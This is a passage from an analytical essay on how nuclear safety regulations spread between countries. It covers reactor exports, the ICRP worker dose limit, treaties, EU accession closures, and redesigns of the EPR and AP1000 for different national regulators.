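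Taiwan is a useful case because it lost its place in the IAEA to Beijing in 1971, so the agency probably had less influence there. General Electric and Westinghouse supplied all six of its operating reactors. In the 1990s Taiwan ordered two more from General Electric, using a design the NRC had certified. By then the United States had created a shorter licensing route for certified designs, with a single combined licence. But the Atomic Energy Council's *The Republic of China National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2004) explains that this route did not apply in Taiwan, which still licensed reactors in two steps. Taiwan had copied the older American process and kept it after the United States introduced the shorter route.

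Taiwan did adopt other American reforms. Between 2002 and 2008 its three plants switched to improved technical specifications (the operating limits attached to a licence), which the NRC had designed to focus on the most important limits. The Atomic Energy Council also set up a compact version of the Reactor Oversight Process.

### What Japan did not copy

Japan bought its first light-water reactors from American companies, and its 1970 design guide drew on American criteria. Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor was a General Electric plant with an American layout that put diesel generators in a basement. This was reasonable at many American sites but dangerous on a coast exposed to tsunamis.

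Later American requirements had much less effect in Japan, which did not follow the 1988 American rule on blackouts. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American operators to prepare for the loss of large areas of a plant to fire or explosion, and it told Japanese officials about the measures. The officials did not pass this information on to the utilities, according to the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident.

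By then Japan had its own reactor manufacturers and a long-established regulatory system, and it no longer depended on American advice. This fits the idea that countries copy safety rules largely because they depend on the seller's expertise. It fits less well with the idea that they copy rules because they learn which precautions are useful, since Japanese officials knew about a useful precaution and ignored it.

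### Soviet exports

For the VVER-440/230, their oldest standard export model, Soviet designers trusted strong pipes and a large volume of cooling water to prevent a serious leak. They did not design for the sudden break of a main cooling pipe, which was the central test of an American design. The model therefore had neither a Western-style containment building nor a proper emergency core cooling system.

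East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria all bought Soviet reactors. Moscow also directed their safety regulation, so these countries came closer to outright coercion than any buyer of American reactors. When Soviet officials withdrew in 1989, the former satellites had no reactor safety laws of their own. A Western expert described the old reactors at Greifswald in East Germany as "incredibly far off" Western requirements, and reunified Germany closed them in 1990.

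Western governments then tried to change the rules elsewhere. Estimates for bringing the region's reactors up to Western standards reached $20 billion, which nobody would pay. The G7 group of rich countries called for the oldest reactors to close but did not offer to finance replacement power, and the reactors' owners kept running them. Some governments realised that they could consult American, French, British and German advisers and choose the answer they liked best. One NRC official, Jack Ramsey, worried that some wanted Western risk calculations only to "cook" favourable numbers. This is the clearest sign of competition pushing standards down, though the competition was between advisers. The European Union later had more success because it could offer membership in return for closures.

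### Loviisa

Finland bought reactors of the same Soviet family but ended up with a very different plant. Its state power company ordered two for Loviisa, on the south coast, at the start of the 1970s, largely because trade with the Soviet Union was so important. The Finnish authorities drew on American design criteria and insisted on a containment and on emergency cooling that could cope with the largest pipe break.

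The standard Soviet design did not include such a containment, so the Finns built one under licence from Westinghouse. It holds large baskets of ice that would condense the steam from a broken pipe. This would keep the pressure down, so the building does not need to be as strong as an ordinary containment. Siemens supplied the control systems. Engineers nicknamed the plant "Eastinghouse". The first reactor started up in 1977.

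Loviisa and Greifswald had closely related reactors from the same supplier, so physics and the seller's rules can't explain the difference between them, but their buyers were different. Finland had engineers who could specify what they wanted, and it could buy elsewhere, as another Finnish company did when it chose Swedish reactors a few years later. East Germany had much less freedom to refuse what the supplier offered.

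Loviisa is also the best evidence that safety rules spread through learning. The United States was not selling the reactor and could not impose its rules, and the Finns had to understand the American criteria well enough to apply them to a Soviet design. A government that only wanted to look modern could have copied the text of the criteria without changing the reactor.

### Do buyers import leniency too?

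At the time of purchase, an imported reactor clearly comes with the exporting country's safety standards. Bulgaria got a reactor without a containment because the Soviet Union built them that way, and South Korea got an American plant with weaknesses that the Three Mile Island accident would soon expose. Both countries later needed large upgrades, which shows that imports can bring lax standards as well as strict ones.

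After a country buys a reactor, relaxations of the exporter's rules seem to reach it more slowly than new requirements. Korea received advice on Three Mile Island within three years of the accident. The NRC introduced its more flexible oversight system in 2000, and Spain followed in 2006. Korean regulation still relies mainly on fixed requirements and has not formally adopted the American practice of adjusting scrutiny to calculated risk. Since 2000, American plants have been able to extend their 40-year licences by 20 years, but Taiwan allowed this only in May 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Taipower applies to restart Maanshan plant*). Taiwan's delay was due at least as much to its policy of abandoning nuclear power as to caution about safety.

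Owners have an interest in speeding this up. Almaraz's operator argued for a longer plant life by pointing out that its American "twin", North Anna in Virginia, has a licence for 80 years (World Nuclear News' *Spanish regulator supports Almaraz licence extension*). In these examples, buyers copied flexibility rather than lower standards.

American companies supplied only four of the first 33 exported reactors begun after 2000, while Russia and China supplied 19. The Russian plants for Belarus, Hungary and Egypt follow the newer Leningrad II design, which includes the full containment that Finland once had to add to its Soviet reactors itself. This suggests that buyers don't simply accept whatever the leading exporter once considered safe enough.

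## How do international bodies spread nuclear safety rules?

International bodies have spread radiation limits to almost every country, although they have hardly any power to impose them. They have had much less success with rules on reactor design, which can cost owners far more. The main body with real power is the European Union, which can take member governments to court and has made countries close reactors as a condition of joining.

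### From 50 millisieverts to 20

The limit on a nuclear worker's annual radiation dose shows how an expert committee's recommendation can become national law. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommended a limit of 50 millisieverts (mSv) a year. It justified this limit by estimating that the average worker, who received about 5 mSv, faced no more risk than workers in other safe industries.

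During the 1980s, researchers recorded more solid tumours among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The pattern suggested that radiation raises a person's existing cancer risk by a percentage, so the extra cancers would keep growing in number as the survivors aged. By 1990 the ICRP had raised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer from 1 per cent per sievert to 4 per cent for workers. It also stopped judging the limit by the average worker and looked at someone who received the full permitted dose every year. It decided that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year was about the most that such a worker would accept. Over a career from 18 to 65, the sums are roughly:

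Most acceptable risk: 47 years × 0.1% = 4.7%

At 50 mSv a year: 47 × 0.05 Sv × 4% per Sv = 9.4%

At 20 mSv a year: 47 × 0.02 Sv × 4% per Sv = 3.8%

The old limit clearly failed this test, but the test did not determine that the new one should be 20 mSv. A limit of 25 mSv would just have passed counting only fatal cancers, while 20 mSv came out at about 5 per cent once the ICRP added an allowance for non-fatal cancers and hereditary harm. Roger Clarke, a former chairman of the ICRP, describes the decision in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011). The drafting group proposed a flat limit of 20 mSv, and the commission's 12 members split six to six in the only vote Clarke knew of. Dan Beninson, then chairman, favoured the flat limit but would not use a casting vote. The members compromised on an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with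 no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

The recommendation then became the basis for both international standards and European law. In 1991 the IAEA, the World Health Organization and four other bodies set up a joint secretariat to write the international Basic Safety Standards. Hundreds of experts from their member countries took part, according to Gonzalez in *Radiation safety*. Before the standards were finished, the European Commission proposed a directive in 1993 under the Euratom treaty, which covers nuclear matters for members of the European Union. Ministers adopted the directive in May 1996, and governments had until 13 May 2000 to write it into national law, as the European Nuclear Society's *Euratom basic safety standards* explains.

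| Year | Step | Worker limit, mSv |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | ICRP advice | 50 in any year |
| 1990 | New ICRP advice | 100 over five years, at most 50 in one |
| 1991 | American rule | 50 in any year |
| 1996 | IAEA standards | 100 over five years, at most 50 in one |
| 1996 | Euratom directive | 100 over five years, at most 50 in one, or a stricter annual limit |
| 1999 | British regulations | 20 in any year, with exceptions |
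| 2013 | New Euratom directive | 20 in any year, with exceptions |

Britain chose the stricter option, a flat limit of 20 mSv a year. Most British employers already kept doses well below that, partly because an earlier rule made them investigate whenever a worker reached 15 mSv, and many had come to treat 15 as the limit. A minority wanted to average doses over five years. The government allowed this under strict conditions, but employers have rarely, if ever, done it. *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) made 20 mSv in a single year the normal limit across the European Union, and a national authority must approve anything higher. European law is therefore closer to the flat limit that half the ICRP voted against in 1990 than to the five-year average the ICRP still recommends.

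Countries outside the Union adopted the new limit without a legal duty to do so. *Resources Needed to Implement ICRP 60 Recommendations at the National Level* (Valentin and Bines, 2012) surveyed 11 countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea, and all had adopted the main limits. Japan's Ministry of the Environment lists the same limit for Japanese workers. The ICRP claimed that nearly all countries had put its 1990 limits into law.

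Governments took between 3 and 14 years to go from first proposal to full compliance with the 20 mSv limit, and most waited until they were revising their radiation laws for other reasons. The long notice helped companies adapt, and the change turned out to be cheap. British officials expected it to cost about £839,000 at the start and £1.2 million a year after that, mostly because employers would have to monitor 5,200 more workers. The actual number of extra workers was about 500. Employers have little reason to fight a rule that requires so little of most of them, so the spread of this limit is weak evidence that expensive rules would spread as easily.

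### Why the United States kept 50

The NRC issued its last major revision of the American radiation rules in May 1991, months after the ICRP had changed its advice. The revision mostly followed the ICRP's 1977 advice, which was by then 14 years old. According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Policy and Technical Direction to Revise Radiation Protection Regulations* (2012), the agency left out the ICRP's new worker limit because it had not included that limit among the options on which it asked the public to comment.

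That explains 1991 but not the decades since. In 2002, the NRC decided to wait for the ICRP's next review, and its voting record included the argument that ALARA had already reduced workers' doses without a lower limit (NRC, 2002). By 2012, the agency's staff had changed their minds. They agreed that ALARA kept the vast majority of workers below 20 mSv, but a few still came close to 50 mSv every year. They also noted that most American rules relied on a risk estimate about a quarter of the one behind the 1990 advice.

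The NRC's staff recommended working towards a limit of 20 mSv. Most companies and hospitals that commented opposed this, saying that a lower limit could disrupt medical care and industrial work. The staff asked for details to support these objections but received little. Even so, in December 2012 the NRC's commissioners refused to let the staff develop the case for a lower limit (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2012).

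American law made refusal easier. The staff acknowledged that many of their proposals went beyond what the public needed for adequate protection, so the agency would have had to justify them under its backfit rules. The agency faced no pressure from a treaty or court to adopt them. The United States also has far more reactors and radiation specialists than most countries, and did not need to rely on another body's judgement.

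The gap between the US and ICRP dose limits may soon grow. The NRC (2026) describes its latest proposal as keeping the existing limits. But the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, says in *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) that the proposal would let some workers receive 100 mSv in a single year if they received no more than 250 mSv over five years. The ICRP's five-year limit is 100 mSv. The proposal would also abolish ALARA, which had been the NRC's main reason for not needing a lower limit.

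### What Chernobyl set in motion

Before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, no treaty required governments to keep their reactors safe. The fallout crossed most of Europe, which made it much harder to argue that reactor safety was a purely national matter. Operators acted first, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. WANO sends teams from one company to inspect another company's plants. The reports are confidential, which probably makes staff more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking whether a plant has fixed its problems.

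Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. By 2015 it had 77 parties, including every country with nuclear power plants except Iran. The Convention's duties are binding but general. For example, a government must keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, consider natural hazards when approving a site, and prepare for emergencies. The Convention does not specify how strong a containment must be or how long a plant must survive without power.

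The IAEA's safety standards are more specific, but they are voluntary. Meserve describes three layers: fundamentals that every country should meet, requirements that new plants should meet in full and old ones where reasonable, and guides to good practice. Many regulators refer to the standards when they write national rules.

Governments check one another's compliance with the Convention through peer review:

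1. Every three years, each government writes a report on how it meets its duties.
2. Other governments read the report and send questions.
3. Officials meet in Vienna in groups, each with up to seven or eight nuclear countries, and discuss every report in turn.
4. The group agrees on a list of good practices and challenges, and the government reports on its progress at the next meeting.

A government that does badly faces only criticism from its peers. Japan's 2010 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) claimed that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS", a year before the Fukushima accident. In *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015), the nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs argues that Japan had probably been failing in its duties on independent regulation and safe siting. The other governments had a chance to notice but did not press Japan hard enough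 to change anything. This is a serious failure for a system that relies on peer review, though nobody can count the accidents that such reviews may have prevented elsewhere.

Lenders tried to do more by attaching conditions to funding. In the early 1990s the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development managed a fund for urgent repairs at Soviet-designed plants. Bulgaria accepted a grant and agreed to close its four oldest reactors at Kozloduy within a few years, provided it could replace their power. It was still running all four when the decade ended. The grant was small compared with the value of the electricity, so Bulgaria had little reason to hurry.

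### The price of joining the European Union

Membership of the European Union was worth far more than a repair grant. Three candidate countries agreed to close eight Soviet-designed reactors between them as a condition of joining:

| Country | Joined | Reactors closed | Closure dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2004 | Ignalina 1 and 2 | 2004, 2009 |
| Slovakia | 2004 | Bohunice V1, two units | 2006, 2008 |
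| Bulgaria | 2007 | Kozloduy 1 to 4 | 2002 (two), 2006 (two) |

Ignalina's reactors were the same type as Chernobyl's, and the other six were an early model without a Western-style containment. The Union did not demand the closure of every Soviet-designed reactor, and Hungary and the Czech Republic kept and improved their later models.

These closures are the clearest case of coercion in the spread of nuclear safety rules. Lithuania got about 70 per cent of its electricity from Ignalina. In a 2008 referendum, about nine in ten voters wanted to keep the second reactor running, but turnout fell just short of the required 50 per cent. Bulgaria had spent heavily on Kozloduy 3 and 4, and an IAEA team reported favourably on the improvements in 2002. The EU still insisted on closure, though it provided almost €4 billion in aid to the three countries up to 2020. Russia and Armenia, which were not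 candidates for EU membership, were still running reactors of the same family as Kozloduy's in the 2020s.

### Common rules inside Europe

Existing members were slower to accept common rules for themselves. In 2003 the European Commission proposed binding rules on reactor safety, but several governments blocked them. Ministers adopted a nuclear safety directive in 2009. Like the Convention, it required an independent regulator and regular outside review, and most of its other duties were similar too, but the Commission could now take a government to the European Court of Justice for neglecting them.

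National regulators supplied the technical detail. In 1999 their heads formed the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), at first partly to judge the safety of reactors in EU candidate countries. That raised the awkward question of whether their own countries' rules were consistent. By 2006 the group had agreed on about 300 specific requirements for existing reactors, called "reference levels". Each regulator compared its national rules and plants with these, let colleagues from other countries check the results, and promised to close the gaps by 2010.

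WENRA's reference levels have no legal force, but they are precise enough for one regulator to check whether another has kept its promise to adopt them. After Fukushima, for example, WENRA added a level on natural hazards. It requires designers to protect plants against floods and earthquakes of a severity expected no more than once in 10,000 years. A regulator could much more easily claim to have met a vague duty to consider natural hazards.

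### Stress tests after Fukushima

Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, European leaders asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the European Union. Switzerland and Ukraine joined voluntarily. Operators had to assess how each plant would cope with an earthquake or flood worse than it was designed for, and with the loss of all electrical power or all means of cooling. National regulators reviewed these assessments, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' work.

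The reviewers thought no reactor had to close at once, but they recommended improvements at almost every plant. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. The European Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total. It could not order governments to carry them out, so it relied mainly on published national plans and further peer review. Taiwan, Armenia and Belarus later carried out similar tests and invited European reviewers, although European law did not apply to them.

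Governments also tried to improve the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In August 2012 they agreed to change its guidelines to ask for more in national reports, including how each country protects its regulator's independence and how its plants would cope with several reactors failing together. Officials changed the guidelines rather than the treaty because an amendment would take much longer, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 91* (2013). The new guidelines were still cautiously worded, describing the IAEA's standards as valuable guidance to which governments "could" refer in their reports.

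In July 2014 the European Union went further and amended its safety directive. New reactors must now be designed to avoid releases of radioactive material that are large or that happen before there is time to protect the public. Owners of existing reactors must use the same goal as a guide and make any improvements that are reasonably practicable.

### The Swiss proposal

Switzerland wanted a similar goal for the whole world. Soon after Fukushima it had joined Russia in suggesting that the IAEA's standards and peer reviews be compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland tried a narrower approach, proposing an amendment to the Convention that would require designers of new plants to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. The same aims would apply to existing plants.

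Few governments objected to the requirement for new plants, but they disagreed about old ones. European regulators had made owners upgrade their reactors continually for years. The NRC had imposed fewer expensive design changes, and Hibbs reports that American experts thought many reactors might have to close if the treaty required major rebuilding. The United States and Russia both opposed the amendment, although Russia had earlier supported compulsory reviews. Breaking Energy (2015), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes their opposition to the cost of upgrades, but adds that American officials denied this and said their existing controls were adequate. The denial is hard to accept in full, because the United States had about 100 reactors, most of them more than 30 years old.

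Each exporter wanted to be sure that the new wording would not favour a rival's way of handling a melted core. Westinghouse's AP1000 is designed to keep the core inside the reactor vessel, while French and Russian designs catch it underneath.

The amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties and then ratification by three-quarters of them. By the time governments met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, its opponents had made sure it would fail. The meeting instead adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal force. France's regulator regretted that the declaration "does not strengthen the legal obligations of the signatory states".

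The failure is good evidence that strict rules do not spread automatically, even soon after a major accident. It also suggests that the resistance is to rules for existing reactors, which threaten companies that already have a great deal to lose. Governments readily accept strict rules for unbuilt reactors because no owner has to pay for them now. Even the European directive, which does bind governments, requires only reasonably practicable improvements at old plants.

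### Do regulators simply follow one another?

Robin Hanson's 2020 Overcoming Bias post, *The World Forager Elite*, offers an explanation that hardly depends on treaties or directives. Hanson asks how overregulation in one country could kill a technology everywhere, since rivals should be keener to try a useful technology if one country gives it up.

Hanson argues that well-connected people around the world talk to one another and settle on a shared opinion, much as a band of hunter-gatherers settles a dispute by gossip. Regulators then follow that opinion because they will get more blame for a failure if they were doing something unusual. Hanson's other examples include aviation rules, human cloning and the sudden worldwide turn to lockdowns in early 2020. In an addition to the post, Hanson credits John Nye with the point that the first few countries able to use a new technology set the rules,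 which cautious regulators elsewhere later hesitate to defy. Hanson concedes that nuclear power may be a special case, because of its link with weapons and because few countries can afford to build reactors in their own way.

Regulators may instead agree because they have read the same evidence. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that rules in most industries naturally drift towards best practice. Hanson had already countered in the post that many shared policies are not obviously right and that regulators sometimes all change course without strong new evidence.

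The worker dose limit gives some support to both sides. The 1990 change followed new evidence, which counts against Hanson. But the evidence did not require a limit of exactly 20 mSv a year averaged over five years. If each government had worked out its own limit, some would surely have chosen 15 or 25, so they were clearly copying. Still, a small country that copies a specialist commission may just be making sensible use of evidence it cannot analyse itself.

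The French utility EDF is a better example for Hanson. In a 1993 paper, it doubted the ICRP's model of risk at very low doses but still favoured following the new advice. Valentin and Bines report in *What Resources Were Needed to Implement ICRP 60* that international consensus was one of its reasons. The others were that the advice aimed to improve protection and that better planning of radiation work also made plants more efficient.

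Hanson's theory does badly on larger questions. Political leaders everywhere watched the Fukushima accident on television but responded very differently. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power, Britain kept its plans for new reactors, and China paused approvals before returning to rapid construction. The regulators who disagreed over the Swiss amendment had also been meeting regularly for years. American and European regulators still took opposite positions on how to treat old reactors, which suggests there was no world consensus on the question.

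Separating the two explanations requires cases where the evidence conflicts with prevailing opinion. If regulators follow evidence, their rules should loosen when a hazard turns out to be smaller than they thought. In 2007 the ICRP reduced its estimate of the total harm per sievert to workers by about a quarter, mainly because hereditary effects now seemed much rarer, but it left its dose limits unchanged. In 2011 it concluded that radiation causes cataracts at lower doses than it had believed, and cut the recommended limit for the eye from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20. The European Union adopted that cut within three years.

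This difference fits Hanson's point about blame, since a regulator who relaxes a limit alone is easy to blame if anything goes wrong. But a quarter is a small change in such an uncertain estimate, so the ICRP could reasonably have left the limits unchanged. The American proposal to abolish ALARA may be a better test. Other governments have access to the same studies as the NRC. If many of them drop ALARA soon after the United States does, without any important new findings about low doses, it will be hard to argue that they were following the evidence.

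## How alike are national rules in practice?

Governments agree closely on the principles of reactor safety but much less on the details. Companies have had to redesign the same reactor for almost every country that wanted it. All the main nuclear countries have demanding rules, but none seems strictest on everything. This looks more like several national ratchets influencing one another than a single worldwide one.

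People who call nuclear rules uniform may mean that regulators share principles, such as requiring an independent back-up for vital equipment. They may mean that regulators are equally stringent, so a reactor must be about as safe in one country as in another. Or they may mean that the rules match in detail, so a company could build the same design in any country.

In *Different Interpretations of Regulatory Requirements*, a study for the World Nuclear Association, Carson (2021) finds that every country with civil nuclear power applies the same fundamental standards. But Carson and two colleagues explain in Nuclear Engineering International that experts derived these standards from existing national rules and kept them general enough to fit every country's system. A government can therefore agree with them without having changed its own rules.

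### Fixed rules and safety cases

The American NRC mostly tells applicants what to do. To license its AP1000 reactor, for example, Westinghouse had to sort pumps, valves and cables into safety classes using federal regulations and named engineering standards. A part's class determines how carefully the supplier must make and test it.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British reactors, sets goals instead. The operator must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the plant is safe enough, and inspectors decide whether the argument is good. Risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard related to ALARA that covers accidents as well as routine doses. An operator can refuse an improvement only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

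Bredimas and Nuttall, in *A Comparison of International Regulatory Organizations and Licensing Procedures*, looked at seven countries as they stood around 2006 and found that only Britain had a non-prescriptive system. Licensing procedures varied widely too:

| Country | Who issued licences | Time limit | Public hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety regulator, with a minister's consent | None | None required |
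| Canada | Independent regulator | 2 to 5 years | Usually at each licence and renewal |
| France | Government | None | At least one |
| Germany (before 1998) | State governments | None | At least one |
| Japan | Government | None | Two |
| Switzerland | Government | None | Extensive, with a possible referendum |
| United States | Independent regulator | 40 years, renewable | At least one |

None of this shows which country demanded the safest reactors. Canada's short licences gave its regulator frequent chances to add requirements, but French regulators inspected each plant thoroughly about every ten years without waiting for a licence to expire. Bredimas and Nuttall also counted six main laws in Canada and more than 25 in Britain. France had fewer than ten acts but over 50 decrees and other orders, because governments had made most of the rules without parliament. The number of laws may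 affect how easy they are to follow, but it is almost useless as a measure of how strict they are.

China was not one of the seven. Its regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, belongs to the environment ministry and bases its design rules closely on the IAEA's. It has licensed French, Russian, Canadian and American designs, so it has had to accept several ways of meeting the same requirement.

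Toke, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Nuclear power in stagnation*, compared China, France, Britain, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They conclude that safety raises the cost of nuclear power mainly because a dangerous reaction is inherently hard to control, not because standards have become stricter. This is hard to reconcile with the American record, where the real cost of a new plant nearly quadrupled between 1967 and 1975 although the reaction was no more dangerous. Engineers did learn more about the hazards in that time, but regulators turned what they learned into stricter standards. Toke and colleagues attribute differences in strictness to national culture. This is plausible but hard to test, because one can usually find something in a country's culture that fits its existing rules.

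### The EPR in four countries

The EPR, a large reactor, should have been the design most likely to be built unchanged in different countries. French and German companies designed it together, partly so that regulators in both countries would accept it. China, Finland, France and Britain have all licensed it. From 2008 to 2021 their regulators exchanged information about it in a working group of the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), an international forum for reviewing new reactors.

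The design changed anyway, and the most expensive changes were to its control systems. It had originally relied on two computerised systems whose technology came from the same company, so both might contain the same bug. This made them vulnerable to a common-cause failure, like the cables at Browns Ferry.

In 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly announced that the EPR's two computer systems were not independent enough, but they did not agree on one solution. The Finnish and British versions have a hardwired back-up, which uses no software. The French plant, Flamanville 3, was further along, so EDF duplicated some safety functions across the two computer systems. According to Carson, every EPR outside France has a different control arrangement from the French one.

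*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the British prime minister, describes how the back-up changed Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where EDF is building two EPRs. Each reactor needed 76 more equipment cabinets. The control panels doubled in size, and the extra cooling equipment took up two more floors in the buildings that house the safety systems. Designing the back-up took more than a decade, and the changes added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost. The report presents this as a difference between Britain and France, but does not mention that Finland had also insisted on a hardwired system.

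The ventilation differs because British analysts classify accidents differently. Analysts in China, Finland and France apply the most pessimistic assumptions to accidents that begin with a single fault, and more realistic ones to most combinations of failures. British analysts also apply the pessimistic assumptions to combinations that are likely enough. The British EPR therefore needed extra chillers, and EDF had to upgrade two ventilation systems that previously had no safety classification to a safety grade.

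France is stricter than Finland on some points. When analysts at Flamanville study fairly common faults, they are allowed to rely on almost nothing except safety-grade equipment, while analysts in Finland may make more realistic assumptions about what the plant can do. Because each country is stricter in places, it is hard to say which has the more stringent rules overall.

Thirteen years of meetings did not remove these differences. MDEP (2021) lists seven common positions on the EPR, including one on control systems and one on the lessons of Fukushima, but states that different regulatory frameworks limited what the group could harmonise. Sometimes the members could only write a report explaining why they disagreed. For example, they assumed different amounts of radioactivity in the cooling water, and traced the discrepancies to each country's data, methods and historical practice rather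 than to the reactor.

Differences in rules do not explain which EPRs took longest to build. The first Chinese unit, at Taishan, took about nine years. Flamanville 3 took 17 years to supply electricity, even though EDF was building it in France under a regulator it had dealt with for decades.

### The 7,000 changes at Hinkley Point C

In January 2024 EDF announced another rise in the cost of Hinkley Point C. It said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, and that these changes required 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. The project's managing director called the changes substantial in a letter to staff, according to the BBC's *Hinkley C*.

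The regulator denied the same month, in ONR's *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024), that its requirements were the main reason for the extra steel and concrete. In October ONR (2024) published a full review of the claim:

- ONR could not identify the 7,000 changes individually. It thinks about 5,000 date from the basic design stage in 2014–18 and 2,000 from the detailed design in 2019.
- EDF itself classed only 7 per cent of the detailed-design changes as significant for safety, cost or schedule.
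- EDF and its partner Areva had proposed 82 changes during the official review of the design, before ONR licensed the site.
- Changes linked to ONR's requirements account for less than 5 per cent of the concrete and steel in the main building contract.

ONR attributes most of the rest to ground conditions in Somerset, lessons from the other EPRs, precautions after Fukushima and EDF's own improvements. Some changes also met the demands of other British agencies, and EDF had blamed British regulations in general rather than ONR.

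EDF's figures clearly exaggerate the regulator's part, but ONR's 5 per cent is also a poor measure. Concrete is cheap compared with redesigning a building, and ONR accepts that the extra floors needed little concrete but a lot of redesign, and that the agreed changes took more effort than EDF and Areva had expected. ONR was also reviewing its own conduct, so it was likely to find its demands proportionate.

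The regulator's best defence is that EDF and Areva never argued that any change was grossly disproportionate, though British law allowed them to. Fingleton's general explanation for such silence is that much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to challenge expensive decisions. That explanation fits Hinkley Point C poorly, because EDF agreed to sell the electricity at a fixed price and has to bear the overruns. Perhaps EDF did not want to quarrel with a regulator whose permission it would need for the next 60 years.

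ONR's review also suggests how strict practice spreads under ALARP. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 already had a hardwired back-up, and ONR took this as a sign that the effort was not disproportionate. Flamanville relied on staff checks alone to keep fire doors shut. ONR did not think this was enough, and EDF added a monitoring system that brought the design into line with Olkiluoto 3. ONR also questioned the fibrous insulation inside the containment, which could come loose in an accident and clog the filters that protect the cooling system. It pointed out that Sizewell B, an older British plant, used metal foil instead.

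In all three cases the stricter plant became the benchmark. The French practice showed that another experienced regulator had accepted less, but this seems to have had little influence. If inspectors treat a precaution at one plant as evidence that others can adopt it, but don't treat its absence elsewhere as evidence that they can do without it, requirements will tend to rise without any treaty or order. Stricter practice may even have spread back to France, since EDF has adopted metal insulation for its next French design, the EPR2. But other reactor designers had already given up fibre, so EDF may not have been following Britain.

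### The AP1000 in America, China and Britain

The AP1000 reactors in China and the United States differ partly because the NRC, the exporting country's regulator, changed its rules. China began building four of these reactors in 2009. That year the NRC adopted a rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash, and Westinghouse strengthened the outer building around the containment. The American reactors at Vogtle have the stronger building, but China's first four follow an earlier version of the design without it.

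Britain then asked for things that the United States did not. In the American design, part of the pool for used fuel is safe only for fuel that has spent enough time in the reactor. The NRC allowed Westinghouse to rely on trained operators and computer programs to keep fresher fuel out of that part. ONR thought people might still misplace fuel, so Westinghouse had to study other solutions, including a redesign of the whole pool that might have held less fuel. ONR also gave the standby diesel generators a much higher safety classification than they have in the United States.

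Nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain, so the cost of these changes is unknown. But the changes suggest that other countries don't simply apply American rules. The NRC had already approved this reactor, and a regulator that only followed the NRC would have had no reason to review the fuel pool again.

### Filters and diesel generators

Some differences between national rules add almost no safety. Hitachi-GE, a Japanese-American company, wanted to build its ABWR reactor in Britain. In Japan, whether a building needs high-efficiency air filters depends on the calculated dose to the public, and the reactor and turbine buildings do not need them. British standards specify them for every exhaust duct. Carson reports that the filters would have cut the public dose by 0.1 microsieverts a year, about 1/350 of the dose from one flight across the United States.

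Suppose, generously, that a million people each avoided that dose every year:

1,000,000 people × 0.00001 rem = 10 person-rem

10 person-rem × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 0.005 deaths

Even under LNT, the filters would prevent one death every 200 years. At the NRC's value of about $5,200 per person-rem, they would be worth $52,000 a year. Hitachi-GE had to redesign the filter rooms and ducts in three buildings. Carson acknowledges that the new filter housings would also have reduced the dose to the workers who change the filters, which was probably the better reason for the redesign.

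Japanese designers put the ABWR's diesel generators inside the reactor building, which is strong enough to survive a severe earthquake. British regulators wanted each generator in its own building, so that a fire or an aircraft crash could not destroy them all. Each layout makes sense for the hazard its regulator worries about most, and it would be hard to call either country more lenient.

Carson took these examples from four reactor companies, which were likely to remember the changes they resented. The study therefore shows that national differences can force major redesigns, but not how often they do. Carson also found that flexible regulators were as capable of demanding big changes as prescriptive ones. In Britain, for example, a company can propose its own solution but cannot know in advance whether the inspectors will accept it.

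### Equally strict but incompatible

Rules can be equally strict in several countries and still force a company to redesign its reactor for each. Imagine three regulators that each require six safety features. Four of the features are the same everywhere, and the other two are different in each country. No regulator is stricter than the others, but a single design that satisfied all three would need ten features:

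4 shared + (3 × 2) national = 10

A company can build one reactor with all ten features and pay for four that any given customer does not need, or it can design three reactors and lose much of the saving from repeating a design. EPR builders mostly designed separate versions. Differences between national rules can therefore raise costs even if no rule is excessive, and they probably account for some of the cost that people blame on strict rules.

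Regulators abroad borrowed selectively from one another and kept their own methods of deciding what was safe enough. They required some things that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not, and accepted others that it would have rejected. These differences weaken the claim that American rules held back reactors everywhere.

For a company that wants to sell one design everywhere, though, separate national rules can act like a worldwide ratchet. In the imaginary example, if one country adds a requirement of its own, the common design needs 11 features. If one country drops a requirement that all three share, the design still needs ten, because the other two have kept it. Unless regulators accept one another's approvals, a single country can make the common design more demanding, but can make it less demanding only by dropping a requirement that no other country has.

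## Why are safety rules hard to relax once adopted?

Safety rules are hard to relax mainly because the people who could relax them gain little from doing so. Officials risk blame, and the companies that know the rules best have already paid to comply. Critics often blame courts and treaties too, but these also slow tightening, so they explain the persistence of rules better than their growth.

### Lopsided blame

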